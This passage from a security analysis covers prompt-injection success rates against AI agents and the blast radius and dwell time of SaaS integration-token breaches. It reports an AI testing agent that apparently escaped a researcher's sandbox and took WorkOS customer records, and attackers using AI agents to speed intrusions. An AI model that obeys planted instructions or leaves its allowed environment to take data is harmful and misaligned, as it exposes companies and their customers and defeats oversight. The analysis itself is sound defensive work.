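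This explanation is weaker for extortion, because extortionists want their victims to know about the theft. Icarus emailed Huntress's staff within days of the Klue theft. A gang that had robbed hundreds of companies through their agents would have sent similar emails, and somebody would probably have traced the thefts to the agents. The lack of such cases is decent evidence against large-scale extortion by this route, but it is almost no evidence about spies or thieves who quietly use what they take.

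Defences may also be working. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his OpenClaw agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Willison took this as a sign that training models to resist injection has made such attacks much harder, though he would still not rely on a model where a mistake could do irreversible damage. An open challenge with a single small secret may not attract the most capable attackers, who could use a working method on more valuable targets.

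The ease of stealing tokens seems the best explanation for why confirmed thefts through misled agents were already scarce in 2025. Better models can't explain it, because researchers were still getting through the defences of major products that year. The ease of stealing tokens has probably mattered less as models have improved, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the scarcity in 2026 is due to defences and how much to attackers' lack of interest or to thefts going undetected.

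### How often injection succeeds

Laboratories and outside testers now publish success rates, but a rate means little without the number of attempts, the task and the safeguards.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%), and every model failed at least once. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several model families, so an attacker may not need a new one for each target.

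Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs a recurring competition of this kind. It built the competition's arena with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several large developers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model made by Reflection. The scenarios involve harm that is hard to undo, such as leaked private data, destroyed files and unintended payments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results on 1,810 attacks selected from the arena.

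| Test | Model and safeguards | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of 13 models | Rate per attempt | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant | Rate per attempt | 8.5% |
| Anthropic's test of an agent using a screen | Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
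| The same | Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| OpenAI's automated attacker | GPT-5.6 Sol | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |
| OpenAI's automated attacker | GPT-6 Astra | Rate per attempt | 0.21% |
| Attacks from Gray Swan's arena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| Attacks from Gray Swan's arena | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% |

The figures for Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, come from VentureBeat. Even without safeguards, the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A company can't infer from a good result on one task that its agent is safe on another.

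OpenAI made progress between the two models, but 0.21% probably understates Astra's vulnerability. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red, the automated attacker in that test, to train its models to resist injection, so Astra was already familiar with that kind of attacker. The Gray Swan figure, which comes from human attackers, is much more worrying. People wrote those attacks by April, months before Astra's release, and someone who adapted them to Astra might succeed more often. It is also unclear whether Sol had the same safeguards as Astra, so some of the drop from 27.0% to 8.5% may come from the safeguards and not the model.

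TechRepublic warns in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* that rates like these are not the probability of a breach in practice. That probability also depends on whether anyone attacks, what the agent can reach and whether the data can get out.

Anthropic has reported the best result so far. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, its coding agent, in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions before they run. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, he reported an attack on auto mode with Opus 5 by the researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time. Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not classic prompt injection, because the model ran harmful code it had been led to download and never followed a planted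 instruction. Both results can be right, because Rehberger found a different kind of failure from the one the 720 attempts tested for.

### What a low rate means over many attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. OpenAI's two rates per attempt then give:

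| Attempts | At 3.77% each | At 0.21% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 32% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 88% |

The improvement from Sol to Astra helps a lot against an attacker who tries ten times but rather little against one who tries a thousand times. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can easily make a thousand attempts.

The table assumes that attempts are independent, which is false in at least one published test. If Opus 4.6's 17.8% had applied independently to each attempt, the attacker would have had a 95% chance of success after 15 attempts and near certainty long before 200. The measured figure after 200 was 78.6%. Most likely, attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others. Astra's 8.5% is also an average over scenarios. It could reflect a small risk in all of them or almost certain failure in one out of twelve,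 and in the second case a company whose work resembled that one would face a risk far above 8.5%.

The same doubt applies to the 720 failures. If the attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.4%. But the testers used only 72 scenarios. If repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to end the same way, there are effectively only 72 results, and the limit rises to about 4%.

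Independence also affects how the harm is spread. Suppose an attacker sends one message to a thousand companies whose agents all run on the same model, and the message has a 0.21% chance of working on each agent. On average it will work on about two agents, whether or not the results are independent. If they are independent, the attacker will probably compromise a few companies. If the message works on either every agent or none, the attacker will nearly always fail but will very occasionally compromise all thousand companies. Real agents differ in their tools and instructions, so their results fall somewhere between these two cases, but a model that many companies share has some of the same danger as a vendor that holds many companies' tokens.

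Real attackers also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. Defenders can learn from them too. David C expects that an attacker will need to refine the text, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. Sending a thousand emails may take little effort, but each one gives someone a chance to notice the attack.

### Whether older automation had the same weakness

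A sceptic could say that none of this is unique to AI. Hardy's compiler misused its authority in the 1970s, and websites have been vulnerable for nearly thirty years to SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command. On this view, the history of ordinary software should already cover agents, because ordinary software can also be misled by its input.

The confused deputy is a useful idea here because prompt injection resembles older flaws, but programmers could fix those completely. With SQL, they can send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database can't treat the text as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix, since a model doesn't separate commands from other text. Designs that limit what an agent can do after reading a stranger's text reduce the damage but don't remove the underlying flaw.

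Older programs also had fewer ways to go wrong. False figures in Dana's customer records could make her forecast wrong, but they could not make the forecasting tool search her mail. A misled agent might do anything its permissions allow.

SQL injection peaked around 2010, when most websites used databases and few were protected against it. It took about a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build models into most of their applications.

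SaaS breaches provide much less guidance on this threat. The closest match is the 2025 telephone campaign, in which attackers misled employees who had genuine authority over their company's Salesforce account. But each employee's approval added a new application that an administrator could find, and a misled agent may leave no such sign.

In the published accounts of the thefts from Drift, Anodot and Klue, no program was misled by what it read. Those breaches support the argument that an agent's tokens are worth stealing and that thieves will use them in the same way. But they provide no evidence of how often planted text will mislead a company's agent or whether anyone would notice. For that, a threat model has to draw on tests and on the few cases like Cline's.

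## Blast radius, or how far one compromised integration reaches

A success rate measures how likely an attack is to work, while the size of the loss depends on the blast radius. The blast radius is everything an intruder could read or change through one compromised integration before someone ends the access, whether or not the intruder does so. Klue's customers have described thefts from only two services, but the blast radius includes all nine services for which Klue used customers' tokens.

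The blast radius has three parts. Direct reach is what one token allows in one customer's account. Fan-out is the number of customers an intruder can reach by breaking into one vendor. Chained reach is whatever else the intruder can access using the stolen data, such as a cloud account whose password someone pasted into a support request.

Dana's company decides what the forecasting tool's token can read, and the vendor decides how many customers' tokens to keep in one place. Nobody really controls chained reach, because it depends on what hundreds of people have typed into records over the years.

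Chained reach also outlasts the original access. When Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August 2025, the intruder could no longer use them to read Salesforce records, but a cloud password copied three days earlier would still have worked until its owner changed it. So the time limit in the definition has to apply to each copied secret separately.

### What one token can reach

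An intruder with a stolen token gets only what both the token's scopes and the account behind it allow. The scopes restrict what the application may request, and the account restricts what the platform will show.

Suppose the forecasting tool asks for permission to read all customer records. If Dana approves it and her account shows only customers in her own region, the token gives access to that region's records. If an administrator approves it, the token gives access to the whole company's records. The consent screen may look the same in both cases, so direct reach can't be worked out from a list of approved scopes alone.

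An intruder can also steal less than the compromised integration can directly reach. In the Drift breach, Cloudflare lost the text of its support cases and the attached contact details (Cloudflare, 2025). The company's timeline shows that the intruder also counted accounts and contacts and requested details of user accounts, so the token evidently gave access to more than the support cases the intruder chose to export.

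### Gainsight and the number of exposed customers

Gainsight sells software that helps companies manage relationships with existing customers, and the software exchanges data with Salesforce. On 19 November 2025, Salesforce told Gainsight that someone outside Gainsight's network was using its tokens. Salesforce revoked all active tokens for Gainsight's applications and temporarily removed the applications from its marketplace, according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025).

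Each abused token worked for only one customer (Krempges, 2025, in Gainsight's archived *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQS*), so the intruder needed a separate token for every victim. Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, reports that the intruder tested about 250 tokens in bulk on 22 October. On 20 November, someone claiming to be responsible emailed Mandiant a file containing 285 tokens.

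Salesforce at first gave Gainsight the names of three affected customers, then sent a longer list on 21 November. A few days later, Gainsight said in *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025) that it knew of "only a handful of customers who had their data affected". Google's researchers put the number of potentially affected Salesforce instances at more than 200, according to TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies affected*. ShinyHunters claimed almost 1,000 organisations, but that figure combined the Gainsight and Drift campaigns.

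As in the other breaches, the figures measure different things. Google estimated fan-out, and its figure is fairly close to the number of tokens the intruder tested. Gainsight counted customers whose data was known to have been affected while the investigation was still running. On 20 November, Krempges had written that Salesforce had not yet provided details of any data theft.

"A handful" is therefore best read as an early minimum. Neither Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* (2025) nor Parameswaran's later account gives a final number.

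### Credentials in the stolen records

The Drift intruder searched customer databases in Salesforce for credentials. Larsen and colleagues list AWS keys and Snowflake access tokens among the targets. Such credentials can end up there because many companies keep their support correspondence in Salesforce, and people with a technical problem tend to paste in whatever might help someone solve it.

Cloudflare published the most detailed account of what such correspondence contained. It searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which programs use to manage a customer's Cloudflare services. The company says it doesn't ask customers to share secrets in support cases, but some share them while troubleshooting. It replaced all 104 tokens and found no suspicious activity linked to them.

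The figure of 104 covers only credentials that Cloudflare itself had issued, because the company built its search tools to find those. Customers may also have pasted passwords for other systems into support cases, so 104 is a minimum for the credentials exposed at this one company. Cloudflare told customers to treat any logs, tokens or passwords they had shared in a case as compromised.

Other victims of the Drift breach found less:

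- Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) lists mostly business contacts, sales account information and basic case data. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that a small number of customers had put sensitive information, such as credentials, in recent case notes.
- Elastic, which makes search software, found no effect on its Salesforce data. The breach exposed one employee mailbox, with read-only access, and a few of the emails in it contained credentials that might still have worked.
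- Sprout Social, which makes software for managing social media accounts, reported exposed contact details and account information but no credentials or support cases.

Cloudflare and Sprout Social had connected the same product to the same platform, but only Cloudflare had to replace customers' credentials, probably because the data exposed at Sprout Social contained no support correspondence. A review of scopes would not have revealed this difference, because permission to read support cases looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that people have pasted passwords into them.

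Read-only access to one inbox gives an intruder very little direct reach, but the Elastic inbox held other people's credentials, so even narrow permissions can expose other accounts.

### From stolen records to the next victim

An exposed credential extends the blast radius only while it still works, and it does harm when someone uses it. Cloudflare's timeline suggests that the Drift intruder meant to use exposed credentials. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce instance, the intruder tried an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from. It may have come from another Drift victim's records.

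If the Drift breach led to the theft of Gainsight's tokens, the Gainsight attack would be a much bigger example of one breach leading to another. TechRadar says the Gainsight attack stemmed from the Drift breach. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce Instances Hacked via Gainsight Integrations* reports that Gainsight was a Drift victim and that Austin Larsen of Google attributed the Gainsight attack to ShinyHunters. FINRA lists a software signature from the Drift campaign among the signs to look for in the Gainsight case. The obvious explanation is that the intruder found Gainsight's secrets in records stolen through Drift and used them to steal the tokens.

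The age of the tokens makes this explanation hard to accept. According to Parameswaran, Gainsight's customers had issued all 285 between October 2017 and August 2023. By late November 2025, only about 23% still existed in Gainsight's systems, because customers had replaced the others. An intruder who used Drift secrets to enter Gainsight in the autumn of 2025 should have obtained current tokens. The file looks much more like a copy made around August 2023, two years before the Drift thefts.

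This doesn't settle the matter, because Gainsight's logs went back only one year and its investigators never found the source of the tokens. They also had to rely on a file sent by the supposed intruder, who may have held more. A Drift victim's records could have contained an old copy of the tokens, although nobody has published evidence of one. The shared signature and Larsen's attribution suggest that the same people took part in both campaigns, but they are not evidence that the Drift theft supplied the means for the Gainsight one. That link remains unproven and, in its simplest form, rather unlikely.

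The breach of Telus Digital, which runs call centres and other support services for large companies, is a better candidate. Cybersecurity Dive reports that ShinyHunters claimed to have found the company's Google Cloud credentials in the data stolen through Salesloft. Telus Digital confirmed a breach but not this explanation, so ShinyHunters is the only source for it. The claim is plausible because the Drift intruder had been searching for cloud credentials.

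Samples of the stolen data that Reuters saw included personal information from at least two dozen of Telus Digital's business customers. If the thieves' account is true, they used a credential found in one set of stolen records to get into Telus Digital, which held data for many other companies, so a single breach again exposed many companies.

The best-documented chain runs from Context.ai to Vercel, where access gained through one company's agent product led to keys belonging to another company's customers.

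### The main incidents compared

An empty cell in this table means that no finding has been published, not that the harm was zero.

| Breach | Direct reach | Fan-out | Chained reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Salesforce records, including support cases; connected mailboxes | About 700 organisations potentially affected | 104 Cloudflare tokens exposed, with no known misuse; Telus Digital, according to the attackers |
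| Gainsight | One customer's Salesforce data for each token | More than 200 instances potentially affected; a handful of customers in Gainsight's early count | |
| Anodot | Mostly data in Snowflake | More than a dozen companies robbed | |
| Klue | Salesforce records; some contact details from Gong | Hundreds of customers; about two dozen confirmed victims | |
| Context.ai | In one known case, "Allow All" access to a work account | Possibly hundreds of users, according to Vercel | An employee's Vercel account, then some Vercel customers' keys |
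| Composio | Mostly GitHub accounts, with a few for Gmail, Jira and other services | 5,042 connections | Other systems, through login links sent to employees' mailboxes |

The fan-out column mixes organisations, instances, users and connections because companies and researchers published figures in different units, so readers can't use it to rank the breaches by size.

Some harm probably occurred in cases where the last column is empty. A company breached with a stolen cloud key sees a valid login and may be unable to tell whose records the key came from. The vendor that lost the original token may not be able to trace the key either, because it can't see what its customers had written in their own databases.

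### How many routes an agent's connectors create

An agent can carry data from one service to another. Suppose Dana's agent has connectors to her mail and the customer database. It could copy a customer's details into an email, which could expose them to an outsider. It could also copy an email into the database, which could put an outsider's text into the company's records.

With *n* connectors, data can move from any of *n* services to any of the other *n* − 1, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) routes. Dana's three connectors give 6 routes. If she adds five more, the agent has eight connectors and 56 routes. An integration that links only two services has at most 2.

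These figures are upper bounds, because the agent needs permission to read the service where a route starts and to write to the service where it ends. If it can read *r* services and write to *w*, and *b* services are in both groups, the number of routes is *rw* − *b*. An agent that can read all eight services but write to only two of them has 8 × 2 − 2 = 14 routes instead of 56, and an agent that can write to none of them has no routes.

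The real number may be lower still. The agent's software might require Dana's approval before anything leaves the company, or load only the connectors a task needs. Many routes are also useless to an outsider, such as copying an email into a calendar that only Dana can see.

The formula counts routes between services, but data can leak without one. An agent that can both read and send mail could forward Dana's whole inbox to a stranger through a single connector. A thief who has stolen the agent's tokens can copy data directly from each of the eight connected services. The 56 routes matter mainly when someone has misled the agent, since text that arrives through one connector may cause the agent to move data between two others.

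Some ordinary integrations also link more than two services. Krempges (2025), in the later *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs*, lists more than a dozen outside services whose keys some Gainsight customers had to replace, including Jira, ServiceNow and BigQuery. Gainsight also moves data into and out of Salesforce. A customer that had connected everything on the list would have more potential routes than Dana has with her eight connectors.

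But Gainsight's customers set up its rules and scheduled jobs in advance, whereas an agent may choose a route for data in the middle of a task. A security team can read Gainsight's list of jobs to learn where data normally flows, but for a general-purpose agent it has to start from every route the permissions allow.

### Fan-out and chained reach with agents

Agents change fan-out least, because it depends on where the tokens are stored, and software without a model involves the same choice. If Dana's employer runs its own agent and keeps the tokens in its own systems, a break-in there exposes one company. If it uses a broker such as Composio, its tokens are stored alongside those for more than a million other connections.

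A wide range of exposed services is weak evidence that a breach was specific to agents. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the tokens stolen from Salesloft covered hundreds of services that its customers could connect, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Sales software had used integrations of that kind for years. A broker for agents may still hold tokens for more kinds of service than a specialised vendor such as Klue.

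Chained reach probably changes more with agents. People connect them to mail, support tickets and shared documents, where Cloudflare's and Elastic's customers had left credentials. The Drift intruder had to copy records before searching them, whereas a misled agent with permission to run programs might find a credential and use it within a single task, leaving defenders no time to replace it. None of the breaches in the table is known to have happened this way. The attack on Cline came closest, because a misled agent gave the attacker a path to the credentials for publishing new versions.

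### Reading, writing and running code

The intruders in the SaaS breaches mostly read data. They wanted records to search for credentials or to use for extortion, and changing those records would have gained them little. At Cloudflare, the intruder deleted the export job afterwards, apparently to hide the theft. Gainsight's integration could write to Salesforce as well as read from it, but the published accounts describe no altered records. Krempges also reported no sign that the attackers had sent phishing emails or used bulk email features.

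The lack of sabotage in these cases therefore reflects the thieves' goals more than the limits of their tokens, so it is not evidence that write permission is safe.

This matters for agents because people often give them permission to change things. An assistant that answers mail has to send it, and a coding agent has to edit files and run programs. These permissions also allow a different kind of harm from theft. A company can still work from its records after a theft, but if an intruder changes a supplier's bank account number, staff may pay the wrong person for weeks before anyone notices. Nobody can reliably recall a sent email, and a program that an agent runs on Dana's computer may do things that no connector was meant to allow.

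A threat model for an agent should list what each connector can change as well as what it can read. The SaaS breaches show roughly how much data a thief will take through a connection, but they are almost no help in estimating how often an intruder would alter records, send messages or run programs, because few of these intruders had a reason to try.

### Whether an agent could have less reach than the tool it replaces

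A company could build an agent that reduces the blast radius. Suppose that Dana's employer replaces the forecasting tool with an agent that receives a new token for each forecast. The token expires after fifteen minutes and allows the agent to read only the date, size and stage of each sale. Someone who stole it could read only those three fields until it expired, whereas the old tool's token gave access to the whole database until someone revoked it.

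The Gainsight breach supports this objection. The tokens in the attackers' file were between two and eight years old, and some still worked. Parameswaran identifies their long life as the systemic problem behind the incident. Tokens with a fifteen-minute lifetime would have expired long before anyone tested them in October 2025.

Another finding from Gainsight offers limited evidence that read-only keys can contain an intruder. CrowdStrike examined several of the company's other products and found only one technical connection between them and the main one, a job that fetched data with read-only keys. Gainsight's summary of CrowdStrike's findings says that this restriction prevented an intruder from moving between the two environments. But CrowdStrike also found no sign of an intruder in those products, so the findings don't show that the restriction stopped an actual attempt.

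The objection needs some care because the emails in Elastic's exposed mailbox contained credentials, even though access was read-only and covered one account. The three sales fields are safer than the mailbox because people don't normally put passwords in a column of dates. To reduce chained reach, a company has to consider what people write in the data as well as whether the agent can change it.

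An agent that uses short-lived tokens also needs a way to get new ones. If it holds a refresh token, or can ask another system for new permission whenever it starts a task, an intruder who controls the agent can get new tokens too. The blast radius then includes everything the agent could obtain before someone stops it, not just what its current token allows. Even if each token is narrow, a hundred issued one after another may together give access to the whole database.

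In practice, an agent may get access to far more than three fields, as the Vercel employee's "Allow All" grant showed. Even when an agent starts with narrow access, users have reasons to expand it. If Dana asks the forecasting agent why a large sale is late, the answer may be in her mail or in a support case, and each extra permission is easy to justify.

The objection is therefore right about what is possible, and it is strongest for tasks that a company can specify beforehand. But for those tasks, the old forecasting tool could have used the same token, limited to three fields and fifteen minutes. The smaller blast radius comes from the permission, which doesn't require an agent.

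## Dwell time, or how long an intruder keeps access

A token that expires after fifteen minutes limits both how long an intruder can use it and how much they can take. Dwell time runs from an intruder's first access until that access ends. A break-in at one company usually has a single dwell time, but a breach that passes through a vendor has several. The Drift intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account in March 2025 and into Cloudflare's Salesforce instance on 12 August, so the two companies could correctly report dwell times that differ by months.

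### Four intervals

Four separate measurements cover most of what a threat model needs:

- Credential lifetime runs from the day someone issues a credential until it expires or someone cancels it.
- Time inside the vendor runs from the intruder's first access to the vendor's systems until the vendor shuts the intruder out.
- The theft period runs from the first copying of customers' data until the intruder can no longer copy any.
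- Revocation delay is the time between detecting the intrusion and cancelling the stolen credentials.

Different organizations control these intervals. Dana's employer can shorten a credential's lifetime by cancelling the forecasting tool's grant once nobody needs it, but only the tool's vendor can search its own servers for an intruder.

The published dates for four breaches leave several gaps:

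| Breach | Credential usable since | First known access at the vendor | Customers' data taken | Detected | Access ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Not published | March 2025 | From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025 | 20 August | 20 August for Salesforce; about 28 August for mailboxes |
| Context.ai | June 2025 at the earliest, when the product launched | Not published; outside researchers suggest February 2026 | Not published | March 2026 for the intruder; April for the token theft | Not published for the stolen tokens |
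| Klue | 2022, for the credential that apparently let the intruder in | 11 June 2026 | 11 to 12 June | 12 June | 12 June for Salesforce; 13 June for all customers' tokens |
| WorkOS | Not published | 25 October 2026 | In bulk on 30 October | 30 October | 30 October; connected services' credentials replaced by 31 October |

In the Drift breach, 12 days passed between the first known theft and the revocation of the Salesforce tokens. The intruder had first entered Salesloft's GitHub account about five months before that theft, but may not have been active the whole time. Salesloft's statement, quoted by SecurityWeek, describes GitHub access from March through June but does not cover July. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained what the intruder did in its environment.

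Salesloft's revocation delay looks very short. In a notice on 20 August, it said it had detected the problem "today", and it revoked the Salesforce tokens the same day. But Krebs on Security reported that the notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without saying that anyone had stolen their tokens. Google announced the theft six days later.

Access to the mailboxes lasted longer. According to the dates Larsen and colleagues give, Google revoked the Drift Email tokens about 19 days after the intruder used them. A vendor can therefore accurately report same-day revocation for one service while an intruder still holds working tokens for another.

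Context.ai found the intruder weeks before it learned that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens too. It closed its cloud environment in the meantime, but that did not invalidate any tokens the intruder had copied. The delay between detecting an intruder and learning what they took can matter as much as the delay before the first alert.

The Klue theft was faster, lasting about one day. Datadog saw the earliest activity at 12:56 UTC on 11 June, and Klue cut off access to Salesforce the next day. If the intruder got in with the forgotten pilot credential, that credential had existed for about four years before the theft.

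### Access that nobody was using

Standing access lengthens a credential's lifetime without anyone deciding that it should. Two older intrusions, at Microsoft and Cloudflare, illustrate how this happens.

In late November 2023, intruders guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that had no second login factor (Microsoft, 2024). The company calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and UK governments attribute it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders used the account to reach an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that they used this application to give their own applications access to company mailboxes.

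The intruders took emails from senior leaders and from staff in the security and legal teams. At first they looked for information about themselves. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after the intrusion began.

Microsoft has not published the application's age, so its credential lifetime is unknown. The company said its current policies would require a second login factor if the same team set up the test environment today. A second factor would have made the account harder to enter, but the application would still have had far more access than a test needed. Microsoft also warns that an intruder can use a malicious application to keep access after the victim closes the account first used to get in, so changing the test account's password in December would not have been enough to remove the intruder.

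Cloudflare's case is more uncomfortable because the company knew about a theft and was already replacing the stolen credentials. On 18 October 2023, it discovered attacks that it traced to a breach at Okta, its login provider. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that a prompt response had contained the incident.

*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, explains that Cloudflare had failed to replace one service token and three service accounts, out of thousands of credentials, because it mistakenly believed they were unused. Even if they had been, that would have been a poor reason to leave them alone, since cancelling an unused credential breaks nothing.

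An intruder began trying these credentials on 14 November, 27 days after Cloudflare discovered the Okta attack, and got into the company's internal wiki and bug tracker the next day. Over the following week, the intruder opened 202 of the 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of about two million tickets, looking mostly for information about access to Cloudflare's systems. The intruder also gathered 76 source code repositories, which Cloudflare treated as stolen. Cloudflare suspected that a state was behind the intrusion.

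On 23 November, the intruder added one of the service accounts to a group of administrators. An automated alert reached the security team two minutes later, and the team disabled the account 35 minutes after that. The intruder's last known activity was the next morning, less than 19 hours after the alert. The team responded fairly quickly, but it had a better opportunity in the 27 days before the first attempt, when replacing four credentials would have kept the intruder out.

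Companies now have better tools for finding unused access. Microsoft, for example, can list applications connected to Salesforce that have been inactive for 90 days or more. A similar list would not have flagged Cloudflare's credentials, because they were in use, but a record of that use could have corrected the mistaken belief that they were idle.

### Why login monitoring missed the thefts

Many security teams look for intruders at login. For example, they get an alert when Dana's account logs in from a new country or when someone tries one password after another. A thief with the forecasting tool's token doesn't log in as Dana, and so doesn't trigger these alerts.

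In its July 2026 analysis of the attacks on Salesforce customers, Microsoft found that the thieves had discovered and copied records without causing the usual login anomalies. They used applications that the victims had approved and the permissions those applications already had. Security teams that focused their monitoring on logins often had little information about what an application did afterwards.

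Microsoft's product therefore monitors connected applications' activity and can raise an alert when one uses a new network address, reads a new type of record or calls an unfamiliar part of Salesforce's interface. These alerts are product features and don't show how the victims discovered the intrusions. The improved version works only for customers with Salesforce's event-monitoring product, so some companies may lack the records it needs.

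Published accounts of the discoveries describe a mixture of signs:

| Intrusion | What revealed it | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight Blizzard | Records of access to mailboxes | Microsoft |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | A service account's new administrator rights | Cloudflare's automated alert |
| Drift | Not published | Salesloft, according to its notice; Cloudflare learned of it from Salesloft and Salesforce |
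| Gainsight | Use of its tokens from outside its network | Salesforce |
| Klue | Suspicious activity from its integration service; unusual connections from outside addresses | Accounts differ: Salesforce alerted Klue on 12 June, while Datadog's timeline has Klue identifying the connections that day |
| WorkOS | Unusually heavy use of a connected system | An employee |

In the three thefts of integration tokens, the customers depended on a vendor or a platform to notice. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual summary of Mandiant's investigations, reports that organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% the year before. That figure covers intrusions of every kind, and companies whose data leaves through someone else's application may well detect a smaller share themselves.

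Unfamiliar network addresses are useful signs of an intruder but easy to overrate. Midnight Blizzard sent its traffic through ordinary home internet connections and changed addresses so often that Microsoft judged lists of suspicious addresses useless against it. Microsoft's investigators relied on mail-access records and what they knew of the group's habits. Address lists can also contain mistakes. Microsoft removed two addresses from its Salesforce analysis after learning that they belonged to a researcher.

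Defenders can also look for behaviour like the Klue thief's. Datadog found bursts of failed requests among the successful ones, because the thief's scripts requested more than Salesforce would return. An integration that has done the same job for a year is unlikely to start failing this way. The number of requests and the range of records also stood out. These signs are harder to disguise than an address, although a patient thief could make them less obvious by copying less at a time.

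### The testing agent at WorkOS

WorkOS sells login and access software to other software companies. An AI agent got into an internal tool that the company's sales staff used to look up customers. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to 25 October 2026 and the bulk retrieval of records to 30 October. The company's monitoring missed both. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system after the retrieval had ended, and WorkOS took the tool off the public internet the same day.

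The agent obtained business contacts, customers' account histories, and summaries of sales calls and support conversations. The company found no effect on data outside its sales and support systems.

At first WorkOS did not know who was responsible. Its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, reported only that someone had used an AI-assisted hacking framework. A security researcher then contacted the company and accepted responsibility. By this account, the agent had been running cybersecurity tests when it left its isolated test environment, and it was never meant to interact with WorkOS.

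WorkOS and an independent forensics firm compared the researcher's request details and timestamps with the company's logs and found that they matched. The match is good evidence of whose agent it was, but much weaker evidence that the intrusion was an accident. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) points out that the account of the escape comes from the researcher, and that WorkOS has not said how the agent got out or what safeguards the researcher had in place. The researcher also told WorkOS that the data had been deleted and never shared, a claim that is difficult for anyone else to check.

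Unlike in the Drift and Klue breaches, the agent in the WorkOS case did not use a token stolen from an integration vendor. It had access for five days but did the bulk retrieval on the last, so an alert on any of the first four days could have prevented most of the loss. The agent was detected because of its heavy use, so one that copied the same records slowly might have gone unnoticed for longer.

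### How fast attackers move

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives some measurements of intrusions in which attackers used AI. It describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including several by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters who had used Claude:

- At one enterprise software company, bulk theft began within hours of the first access.
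- In another intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours.
- After breaching a SaaS provider, one affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations' Microsoft environments, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.

These were real intrusions, but Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so they probably don't represent the typical speed. Anthropic believes AI made the attackers faster, and its account of agents doing most of the work makes that likely, but the three times can't be used to measure by how much because there is no comparison group. Without AI, the same people might have needed days, or only a few hours more.

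Mandiant's figures seem to show the opposite. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time in its 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant has traditionally counted dwell time only up to detection, so the time needed to end the access is additional. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false pretences.

Mandiant (2026) attributes the increase largely to intruders who hide for long periods, often in network equipment that security software doesn't monitor. The increase therefore doesn't mean that data thieves have slowed down, and some criminals have become much faster. One group often breaks in and passes the access to another, which carries out the main attack. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs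 the second group's tools during the break-in.

The 14-day median therefore combines two very different kinds of intruder, thieves and spies, and neither necessarily stays for close to 14 days. A security team that expects to have two weeks to respond will be far too slow to stop a thief like the one who breached Klue. Some intrusions involving one type of hidden software lasted nearly 400 days, so a team that deletes its logs after 90 days, which Kutscher treats as standard practice, may never learn how a spy got in. Gainsight had a year of logs, and that was still too short to reveal where its stolen tokens came from.

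### What agents change in each interval

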